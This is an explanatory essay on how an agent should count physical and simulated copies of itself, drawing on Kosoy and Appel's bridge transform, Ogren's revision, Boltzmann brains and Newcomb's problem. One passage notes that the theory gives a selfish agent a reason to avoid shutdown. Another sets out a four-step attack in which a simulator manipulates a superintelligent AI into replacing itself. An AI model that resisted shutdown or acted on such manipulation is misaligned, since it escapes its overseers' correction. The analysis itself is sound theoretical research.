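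| Version | Histories on which the world runs G | Where the outputs leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 1; then 1, 1; then 1, 1, 0; then 1, 1, 0, 1 | the capacitor and the motor |
| Cut-off | 0; then 0, 0; then 0, 0, 0; then 0, 0, 0, 0 | the capacitor |
| Fed | the same as for the coupled agent | the capacitor and the loose motor line |
| Replayed | depends on where the recording came from | the state bit |
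| Simulated | the same as for the coupled agent | memory cells and the simulated motor |

In this theory, the cut-off copy is an agent running the same program as the coupled agent, but it has a different history because its percepts are all 0s. If the coupled agent has received 1, 1, 0, 1, it can conclude that it isn't the cut-off copy, though it could not have known this before the first percept arrived. The theory has no separate category for a percept line that carries no percepts, so a line clamped to 0 and a sensor in a dark room both count as a run of 0s.

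The fed agent has the same history as the coupled agent, and the theory doesn't treat the coupled agent's history as more real just because a lamp produced its percepts. The same is true of the simulated agent. Kosoy accepts that there is "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing", since the theory gives value only to programs that run and to what they output.

The result for the cut-off copy depends on how finely the hypothesis describes the world. If Φ covers only lamps and motors, the copy's outputs don't affect any state in Φ, because its motor line isn't connected to a motor. The transform then allows G to be unrealized. If Φ also includes the charge on the capacitor, G is realized. The transform never rules out that a program runs, so the finer description settles whether G runs without contradicting the coarser one.

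The theory also differs from Chalmers's on circuits with an unused fault. For Chalmers, the parity circuit with the leaking capacitor implements a different machine, even though it behaves correctly on 1, 1, 0, 1. Kosoy and Appel test G on one history at a time. If, under the hypothesis, the faulty rule and the parity rule give the same outputs on this history, a state that reveals one output also reveals the other, so the world runs G on that history too.

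For the same reason, the test doesn't depend on how a program reaches its answer. Kosoy describes a rule of this kind, under which a machine that runs one program also runs any logically equivalent program. In Oesterheld's example, a machine that runs merge sort would therefore also count as running insertion sort. An agent that wants its copies to think as it does, not just choose as it does, needs a stricter test.

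The three-voltage circuit is less of a problem. Its state reveals the outputs of both the parity rule and the ever-lit rule, so it realizes both programs and we don't need to choose between them.

### Would a recording count?

The replayed agent failed Chalmers's test because its states did not depend on any percepts. Kosoy and Appel's transform varies G's output on a given history, not the percepts, to test whether the world would then be different.

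Suppose the recording came from the coupled agent. If G had output 1 for 1, 1, 0, the agent would have output 1 at the third tick, the recording would contain that 1, and the playback device would set the bit to 1. The replayed states therefore carry information about G's outputs, and G counts as realized. Marks that read 1, 0, 0, 1 by chance would be the same whatever G output, so they would not make G count as running. I think this follows directly from the definition, though neither Kosoy and Appel nor Ogren discusses a playback device. Ogren's grid of 63 objects supports the same conclusion, since it reveals the product without anyone multiplying.

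In practice, the recording may add little. Somebody had to run the agent to make it, and a hypothesis about the whole history of the world includes that run. The theory also doesn't count copies, so the playback doesn't add a second agent. The recording would matter by itself only if the hypothesis began after the original run, or if it left the match between the marks and G's outputs unexplained. Kosoy and Appel want agents to favour simple hypotheses, which should count against an unexplained match.

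The log that did well under Solomonoff induction fails this test because it is a printout of the lamp's readings, which would be the same whatever G output, as long as the motor doesn't affect the lamp. A world with a lamp, a sensor and a printer but no agent therefore doesn't have to count as running G. A printout of the agent's *actions* would pass the test, as the recording does.

### Where the links come from

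The bridge transform works on a hypothesis that already specifies how the physical world varies with the outputs of programs, so it cannot determine which programs a circuit runs from a wiring diagram alone. If the hypothesis described every wire in the parity circuit but not how the voltages depend on G, the transform would not identify G as running there.

Filan asks Kosoy whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answers that the agent starts with a very broad range of hypotheses that link programs to physics in different ways or not at all, and that evidence narrows them down. So the agent still holds beliefs much like bridge hypotheses, but these beliefs treat all programs alike and don't start from the agent's own percept stream. Kosoy has since renamed the approach Formal Computational Realism, and now holds that a physical theory is meaningless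 without beliefs about what programs output.

The theory also depends on leaving those outputs open. Kosoy says that if we replace the set of distributions with one ordinary probability distribution, more or less every program is running all the time. For example, suppose the agent gives each output of a program a probability of exactly one half, and nothing in the world depends on the output. The second condition lets us change every output to 0. That would give 0 a probability of 1, but its probability under the hypothesis is only one half. The only way to satisfy the condition without losing probability is to treat the output as always revealed by the world, even though it isn't.

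The parity rule is simple enough that anyone can work out its outputs, and a hypothesis that includes them makes G count as realized in every world, even an empty one. So the verdicts on the five versions hold only if the hypothesis leaves G's outputs open, as an agent must while it is still choosing what to do.

Kosoy and Appel discuss a related worry that which programs run may not be an objective matter. If a hypothesis assumes a fact about programs, that fact counts as revealed by the world, but a hypothesis is only what some agent believes. They reply that the agent is part of the world. Once it has learned the fact, its physical state carries that information, and another agent that knew this would have to agree that the world reveals the fact. They don't prove a general result, and suggest that someone should look for one.

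### Programs that might always be running

The transform sets a minimum probability that a program is running, but never a maximum below 1. In the one-program example, the probability can be anything from 0.4 to 1. Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave out finer details that depend on further programs. Kosoy tells Filan that even a description in terms of quantum fields might miss smaller things that encode large numbers of suffering people.

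Since the agent plans for the worst case, it cannot usefully prefer that a program not run, because the worst case is always that the program is running anyway. Its losses therefore have to follow what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes the world worse, other things being equal. If an agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room, then a world with neither must be the worst for it and a world with both must be the best, even if it dislikes green.

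For a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel propose the formula

loss = min over experienced histories h of (max over complete histories d that continue h of L(d)),

where L(d) is the loss from living through the complete history d. The agent takes each history that some copy experiences, assumes the worst about how it would have continued if it stops early, and then keeps the best result.

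Suppose the parity agent lives for at most four ticks, and its loss is the number of ticks at which its percept was 0.

| What the world contains | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The coupled agent | one 0 in 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The cut-off agent | four 0s | 4 |
| Both | the smaller of 1 and 4 | 1 |
| The coupled agent, destroyed after two ticks | 1, 1, then two 0s assumed | 2 |
| No agent | four 0s assumed | 4 |

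Making a copy of the agent, even a cut-off one, never increases the agent's loss. Being destroyed counts as the worst possible continuation, which Kosoy and Appel note gives a selfish agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In this example, a world that contains only the cut-off agent is as bad as a world with no agent, because the cut-off agent's history is the worst possible one.

Kosoy and Appel find the principle odd, since people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They suggest, in rough order of plausibility, that people aren't perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the theory, that an agent can never be sure death is really the end, or that we should accept the result. If the third is right, someone who seems to prefer death to a terrible life would be giving some weight to an afterlife.

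### Ogren's revision

Ogren removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. A hypothesis is now a belief about which outputs are true and which ones the world leaves open. The true output must be among those left open, and if it is replaced with another of them, the hypothesis must allow the result. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 in a world where nothing computes it. It also follows that if the world runs one program only when a second program outputs 0, the world must be running the second program too, at least when the second has only two possible outputs.

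To get such a hypothesis from a description of physics, Ogren starts with the original transform, which he calls liberal, and keeps only the distributions that leave as much open as possible. He then adds the distributions that result from changing the outputs in the permitted ways, along with all mixtures. Under this *conservative* bridge transform, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. In the one-program example, the chance that the program runs is 0.4, where the liberal transform allowed anything from 0.4 to 1. An agent can therefore be confident that a program isn't running, which lets the agent want the program not to run. A selfish agent also no longer has to judge a world only by its best-off copy.

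The revision loses a property of the liberal transform, under which a more specific hypothesis never adds new possibilities about which programs run. Ogren gives an example in which the conservative transform does add one. If the agent knows nothing about a program's output or its relation to physics, the conservative transform implies that the output and physics are unconnected, so the program isn't running. If the agent then learns the output, the transform implies that the program is running, which the agent had ruled out when it knew less. Kosoy thinks the original principle still captures something true about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory for these agents the biggest remaining gap.

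If the agent describes the world only in terms of lamps and motors, the liberal transform leaves open whether the cut-off copy on the bench runs G. The conservative transform implies that it doesn't, by the same derivation as before, because nothing in that description depends on the copy's outputs. If the description also includes the charge on the copy's capacitor, both transforms imply that the copy runs G.

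## Which copies should an agent count when it predicts and chooses?

Even if an agent accepts that a copy on a bench runs its program, it still has to decide how much the copy should affect what it expects to perceive and how it acts. The criteria considered so far give different answers, and comparing those answers is one way to judge the criteria.

### One lamp and ninety-nine tapes

Suppose a hundred parity agents have each received 1, 1, 0, 1, so all are in state 1. One is coupled to a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off at the next tick. The other 99 are fed from tapes that have just run out, and a tape reader with no tape sends 0. The agent knows all this but can't tell which of the hundred circuits it is. (One bit of memory can't hold this knowledge, so imagine a cleverer agent with the same percepts.) What probability should it assign to its next percept being 0?

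The answer depends on how the agent weights the copies. It could weight each one by the number of bits needed to locate it, as Solomonoff induction weights reading rules by their length. Suppose it takes 10 bits to locate the agent connected to its sensors and actuators, and 15 to locate each disconnected copy that is fed inputs. Each disconnected copy then has 1/32 of the connected agent's weight.

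| How the agent counts | Share of the coupled agent | Share of the 99 copies | Probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the coupled agent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All equally | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 + 0.99 = 0.995 |
| By location | 32/131 ≈ 0.24 | 99/131 ≈ 0.76 | 0.12 + 0.76 ≈ 0.88 |

Repeating the experiment would not show which figure is right. All hundred circuits are in the same state, so they make the same prediction. If they predict 0, on average 99.5 of them will be right, but the coupled one will be right only half the time. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, describe the same difficulty for anyone about to be duplicated. According to a physical theory, there is one copy now and there will be several later, so the theory leaves nothing uncertain.

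Another problem with equal counting is that it is unclear where two copies become one, as Kosoy explains to Filan using computers. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, and perhaps two servers side by side do too. It is less clear how to count a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or one that just has thicker wires. The 99 fed circuits always carry the same voltages, so a technician could solder their matching wires together into one thick circuit without changing any voltage. Equal counting would then give two agents instead of a hundred, and the probability of a 0 would fall from 0.995 to 0.75.

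Location weighting handles this better. Pointing to one of 99 similar circuits takes about 6.6 bits more than pointing to the group, so pointing to the group takes about 8.4 bits, and pointing to the thick circuit should take about the same. For the same reason, adding copies makes little difference. With a million fed circuits, pointing to each one would take about 28 bits, and the probability of a 0 would still be about 0.88.

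### Minds formed by chance

Cosmologists face a much larger version of this problem. If a universe lasts long enough and keeps undergoing random fluctuations, chance will sometimes assemble a Boltzmann brain with false memories. Fluctuations are rarer the more they lower entropy (roughly, disorder), and Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates the rate for a brain-sized object at about e^(-10^66). A universe as large and old as ours is now would contain practically none. One that lasted e^(10^122) seconds would contain about e^(10^122) of them, compared with at most 10^124 ordinary observers. Cosmologists disagree about whether our universe will produce them, and Carroll thinks it may settle into a state in which nothing fluctuates.

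Carroll disputes the usual argument against a universe full of Boltzmann brains, which is that we would almost certainly be among them and we aren't. He thinks we don't know that we aren't. Someone who sees an office and detects the afterglow of the Big Bang with a telescope is not a bare brain in empty space, but chance could also have assembled the office and the light entering the telescope. Checking again doesn't help, because most observers in such a universe who remember checking twice were also assembled by chance.

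The physicists Hartle and Srednicki argue that a cosmological theory needs an extra part, which assigns a probability to our being each of the observers it predicts. That part could put all the probability on ordinary observers, which is like counting only the agent connected to its sensors and actuators. Carroll objects that this sorts observers by a fact they can't access. He prefers Neal's rule of counting only the observers who have exactly our present data, and counting them equally.

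An example about Jupiter shows why the rule mentions data. Suppose Jupiter has a 50% chance of containing a trillion intelligent beings. If we treated ourselves as a random pick from all intelligent beings, being human would make the Jovians less than 1% likely, before anyone had looked for them. Under Neal's rule, the Jovians don't affect the calculation because their data would differ from ours. Among the parity agents, the rule excludes a cut-off copy that has received 0, 0, 0, 0, but it counts all 99 fed copies and gives 0.995.

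In a universe dominated by fluctuations, Neal's rule implies that we are probably fluctuations ourselves. Our memories would probably be false, including our memories of the evidence for the theory that predicts such a universe. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable because it can't be both true and justifiably believed, and recommends giving it a prior probability at or near zero.

Carroll's argument lowers the probability of a theory that predicts Boltzmann brains with our data. It doesn't show that such a brain is not one of us. The argument depends on counting these brains among the candidates for who we are, because the theory would be harmless if we could leave them out. Carroll explicitly declines to keep the theory and exclude the brains.

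Whether the argument affects the fed copies depends on how their tapes were made. If an agent that learned about the benches through its percepts is probably a fed copy, it probably learned about them from a tape. If a technician punched the tapes from the coupled agent's sensor readings, this evidence is second-hand but sound, and the agent can consistently believe that it is probably a fed copy. If the holes are random, its belief in the benches undermines itself. However, only about one random tape in 2^1000 would match a given stream of a thousand bits, so chance produces copies with the agent's data only in an enormous world.

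Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are cognitively unstable but finds it disturbing to need a special principle against them. He argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning rules them out if we can calculate how probable each theory makes our observations. This argument, too, lowers the probability of the theories but doesn't show whether a matching brain would count as the observer.

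### Induction instead of counting

McQueen and Müller debate Algorithmic Idealism, a view that avoids counting copies altogether, with one defending it and the other criticising it. On this view, an agent is a pattern that includes everything it experiences and remembers, even unconsciously. A person on Earth and a Boltzmann brain can both contain the pattern, but the agent is neither of them, just as the number five is neither the fingers of the left hand nor those of the right. The question "Which copy am I?" therefore has no answer. The agent can still ask what it will experience next, and the chance of each next state is the one that an ideal method of induction, such as Solomonoff's, would assign.

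A Boltzmann brain that survived for a moment would start to receive chaotic radiation unrelated to its memories. No short program prints an orderly past followed by that particular chaos, so induction that favors short programs gives such a future a very low probability, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

The critic replies that the pattern may contain more than the agent notices. The nervous system of an insect near the edge of a table may register the edge, making a fall predictable even if the insect is unaware of the edge. Similarly, the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might register its surroundings, making its disintegration predictable. The advocate answers that the parts of nearly random matter carry almost no information about one another, so the great majority of Boltzmann brains would contain no trace of their surroundings.

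This defence doesn't carry over directly to the fed copies, because their future is an endless run of 0s, which is about the simplest continuation possible, not a chaotic one. Induction would still favour the lamp if the agent's stream had been long and irregular, because a program that switches to 0s has to specify when to switch. After a million ticks that takes about 20 bits, so the probability of a 0 would stay close to 0.5. But if the agent's memories include the story of the 99 tapes, the story is part of the pattern that induction has to continue, and it isn't obvious what probability the rule gives.

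The critic also asks what these probabilities are probabilities of. If a self jumps from one pattern to the next, your sister's self might jump to a Boltzmann brain's future and leave you talking to an empty shell. If a self is only a bundle of patterns, something has to tie them together. The physical world would normally do that, but this view has removed it. The advocate replies that "What will happen to me next?" is a basic question that needs no definition of "me", just as physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what they mean. This may be acceptable for prediction, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to know which circuits its choices will operate through.

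### A simulation built to persuade

If an agent counts simulated copies of itself, whoever runs them can manipulate it. Kosoy and Appel describe a four-step attack involving Kappa, a superintelligent AI in our world whose hypotheses include bridges to its own percepts, and Mu, an agent that lives in a purely hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Kosoy credits the general problem to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

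1. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and writes the simulated percepts somewhere that is easy to point to, such as its own universe's equivalent of electron spins.
2. Kappa compares two hypotheses. In one, its percepts are the pixels of a camera on Earth, which take a long rule to locate. In the other, they are Mu's record, which takes a much shorter one.
3. The second hypothesis wins easily. Kosoy tells Filan that it might be 100 bits shorter, which makes it 2^100 times as probable as the first.
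4. Mu's simulation matches our world up to a chosen moment and then departs from it. For example, Kappa might come to expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program and something terrible if it doesn't. By the time the prediction fails, Kappa has already replaced itself.

Threats work even better than promises. If Kappa always obeys, it never finds out whether the terrible thing would have happened.

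A single copy that is easy to locate can affect the prediction more than the 99 tapes. Suppose the only rival to the coupled agent is one simulated copy that takes 5 bits to locate, and its next percept is certain to be 0. The copy has 32 times the coupled agent's weight, so the probability of a 0 is 32.5/33, or about 0.985. Mu could also attack equal counting by running more copies. A rule that counted only coupled agents would resist both attacks, but Kappa can't check whether it is coupled, so it would have to assume that it is. Carroll objects to the same kind of assumption in the rule that counts only ordinary observers.

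Kosoy and Appel respond by changing the weights. Since their hypotheses need no rule for locating percepts, Mu gains nothing by making its record easy to find. They say such attacks remain possible, but that the hypotheses behind them would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. They don't deny that the simulated Kappa is Kappa. If it ran Kappa's program, it would be right to suspect that it was in a simulation. The attack is therefore a reason to give such copies little weight, especially before an irreversible choice, but it doesn't show that they aren't the agent.

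### A choice that moves no motor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is in place before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes seems to gain an extra $1,000 either way.

Now suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of the agent and watching what it does. The simulated choice moves no motor outside the simulation, but it determines whether the predictor fills the closed box. If the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, it has to consider both possibilities. Let p be the probability that it is the simulation. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 with probability 1 − p and loses $1 million with probability p, and these balance when

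1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p, so p = 1/1,001.

An agent that gives the simulated copy more than about a tenth of a percent should therefore leave the $1,000. One that counts only coupled agents sets p to 0, takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. (The argument assumes that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. If each cared only about its own money, the simulated agent would have no reason to hold back.)

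The simulated agent in this case differs from the agent that receives inputs but has a loose motor line, because somebody reads the simulated agent's output. If nobody did, its choice would not affect the boxes.

Newcomb's problem doesn't prove that the simulation is the agent. A comment on *Naturalized induction* mentions Stuart Armstrong's point that it shouldn't matter whether the predictor simulates the agent or predicts its choice some other way. A predictor that worked out the choice by studying the agent's source code might not run anything that counts as a copy, but the agent would have the same reason to leave the $1,000.

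Counting the predictor's simulations causes trouble for Kosoy and Appel's selfish agents, which may have to treat a bad outcome in a simulation as their own. Kosoy and Appel suggest two repairs. If the predictor ends each simulation once it has its answer, the simulated copies aren't the best-off ones, so they don't affect a selfish agent's loss. Alternatively, the agent could be designed to be unselfish and count only copies in "baseline reality". This second repair would bring back something like a preference for coupled agents, but as part of what the agent wants rather than a fact about which copies it is.

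### Two rooms and two worlds

*Naturalized induction* gives two examples where what an agent should do depends on which copies it counts. Oesterheld uses them to test two standard theories of choice: causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect to be true if it takes it, including what similar agents are likely to do.

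In "One Button Per Agent", two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of value and the second's destroys 50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you. If the second is too, and you think you are equally likely to be either, pressing the button is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5 by causal reasoning. Pressing is worthwhile only if the chance that you are the second agent is below 1 in 51. If the second agent isn't an instance of you, pressing is the right choice under causal decision theory. It is still the wrong choice under evidential decision theory if the agents are closely correlated, because your pressing is a sign that the other agent presses too, and the two presses together are worth −49.

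"One Button Per World" has the same buttons, but the agents are in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. If the second agent isn't an instance of you, your existence rules out its world, and pressing is safe on either theory.

| Problem | Theory | If the second agent counts as you | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | causal | don't press | press |
| One Button Per Agent | evidential | don't press | don't press |
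| One Button Per World | causal | don't press | press |
| One Button Per World | evidential | don't press | press |

We can suppose that the second world contains a fed agent, whose percepts come from a tape but whose button works. If the two worlds are equally likely and an agent must see a real room to count as you, you should press. The agent in the second world has the same percepts and runs the same program, so it presses too. This policy has an expected value of −24.5 before anyone knows which world is actual. The criterion excludes the fed agent because of where its percepts come from, even though its output does as much harm as anyone's.

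Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective fact about which processes are instances of an agent, so he proposes a way to choose without one. He adds an imaginary extra agent, a "logical zombie", to every possible world. The real agent pretends to be the zombie and asks what its choice would indicate about each world. Its choice indicates very little about worlds that contain nothing like it, so those worlds usually don't affect the decision.

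With this method, the agent doesn't have to identify its copies, but it is sometimes too cautious. In One Button Per World, the agent never presses, even if the second world obviously contains nothing that runs its program, because it can't use its own existence to rule that world out. The method also doesn't work for causal decision theory. A zombie has no physical effects, so a causal agent that pretended to be one would find every action equally good. According to Oesterheld, a causal agent can count another agent's actions as its own only if it thinks it might be that agent.

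One commenter objects that if there is no objective fact about which agents exist, there can't be an objectively correct theory of how agents should choose. Oesterheld accepts some of this relativism and suggests that a decision theory may be like a prior or an ultimate goal, which people start from but can't justify.

### When the camera fails

An agent can lose its links to the world without being copied. Suppose the coupled agent has received 1, 1, 0, 1 when its light sensor breaks. Its percept line carries 0 from then on, so it is now a cut-off agent in state 1. If only a circuit with a working link to the lamp counts as the agent, then the agent should expect no percepts after the break and has no reason to prepare for any. But the circuit keeps its state, and once somebody mends the sensor it will carry on counting from 1, whatever the lamp did in the meantime. So the agent, like the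 person who has lost their senses, still has a future to predict. If it foresees that it will resume from an old count, it can arrange for a repair and treat its later counts as doubtful.

This is a good reason to count a circuit that loses its links to sensors and actuators, but a weaker reason to count a duplicate that never had any. A criterion based on past links could include the first and exclude the second. However, the agent can't tell from its percepts which it is, since a broken sensor and a finished tape both produce 0s.

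Suppose one of the hundred agents receives ten 0s in a row. The lamp would stay dark that long by chance once in 1,024 times. Suppose also that the sensor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking just before the ten ticks. An agent that counts only the coupled circuit should think a broken sensor and a dark lamp about equally likely. An agent that counts all the circuits equally should be about 99.998% sure that it is a fed copy.

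Suppose also that the agent can ring for a technician by turning its motor. Only the coupled circuit has a motor, so a copy on a bench achieves nothing by trying. If trying takes no effort, the agent should ring even if it is almost certain that it is a fed copy, because its choice makes a difference only if it is the coupled one. If trying takes some effort, the weights it gives the circuits matter again. An agent that counts only the coupled circuit should ring if the repair is worth at least about twice the effort, while one that counts all the circuits equally should ring only if the repair is worth at least about 99,000 times the effort.

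### One criterion or two

The free call shows that an agent can sometimes use the same probabilities for prediction and choice, provided that it also considers what each copy's output would achieve. The same is true of a bet in which a ticket costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if the next percept is 0. If every circuit can buy a ticket and keep its winnings, an agent that counts all hundred equally expects to gain 9.5 cents, and on average 99.5 circuits do win. If only the coupled agent's motor can buy a ticket, the agent should refuse because the only possible purchase loses 40 cents on average, even though its estimate of which circuit it is hasn't changed.

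Some processes matter when an agent chooses even though the agent could never turn out to be one of them, such as a predictor that only reads the agent's source code. Other processes matter when it predicts, even though their outputs have no effect.

| Process | Could the agent's next percept occur there? | Does the agent's choice have effects through it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fed copy with the agent's percepts and a loose motor line | yes, if such copies count | none beyond the bench |
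| Predictor's simulation of the agent | yes, while it runs | it determines what is in the box |
| Predictor that studies the source code without running it | no | it determines what is in the box |
| Cut-off copy that has received only 0s | no, once the agent has received a 1 | none beyond the bench |

When an agent predicts, it should count only copies that share its percepts so far, but when it chooses, it should count any process that reflects its decision and passes it on to something the agent cares about. A causal decision theorist can bring the two counts closer together by treating a predictor's simulation of the agent as somewhere the agent might be, but that doesn't help with a predictor that only studies the agent's code. An evidential agent can handle both kinds of predictor through correlation, though it still needs to know which worlds contain it before it can rule any out.

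Kosoy and Appel's theory covers how an agent chooses but doesn't predict which copy the agent will turn out to be. If the lamp is off at the next tick, the world runs the agent's program only on the history 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the lamp is on, the world runs it on both that history and 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The number of fed copies makes no difference in the theory, and when both histories occur, the theory assigns no probability to the agent's own next percept being 0. Kosoy and Appel consider adding a "theory of epiphenomena" to predict which of several copies "I" will experience, but they don't supply one.
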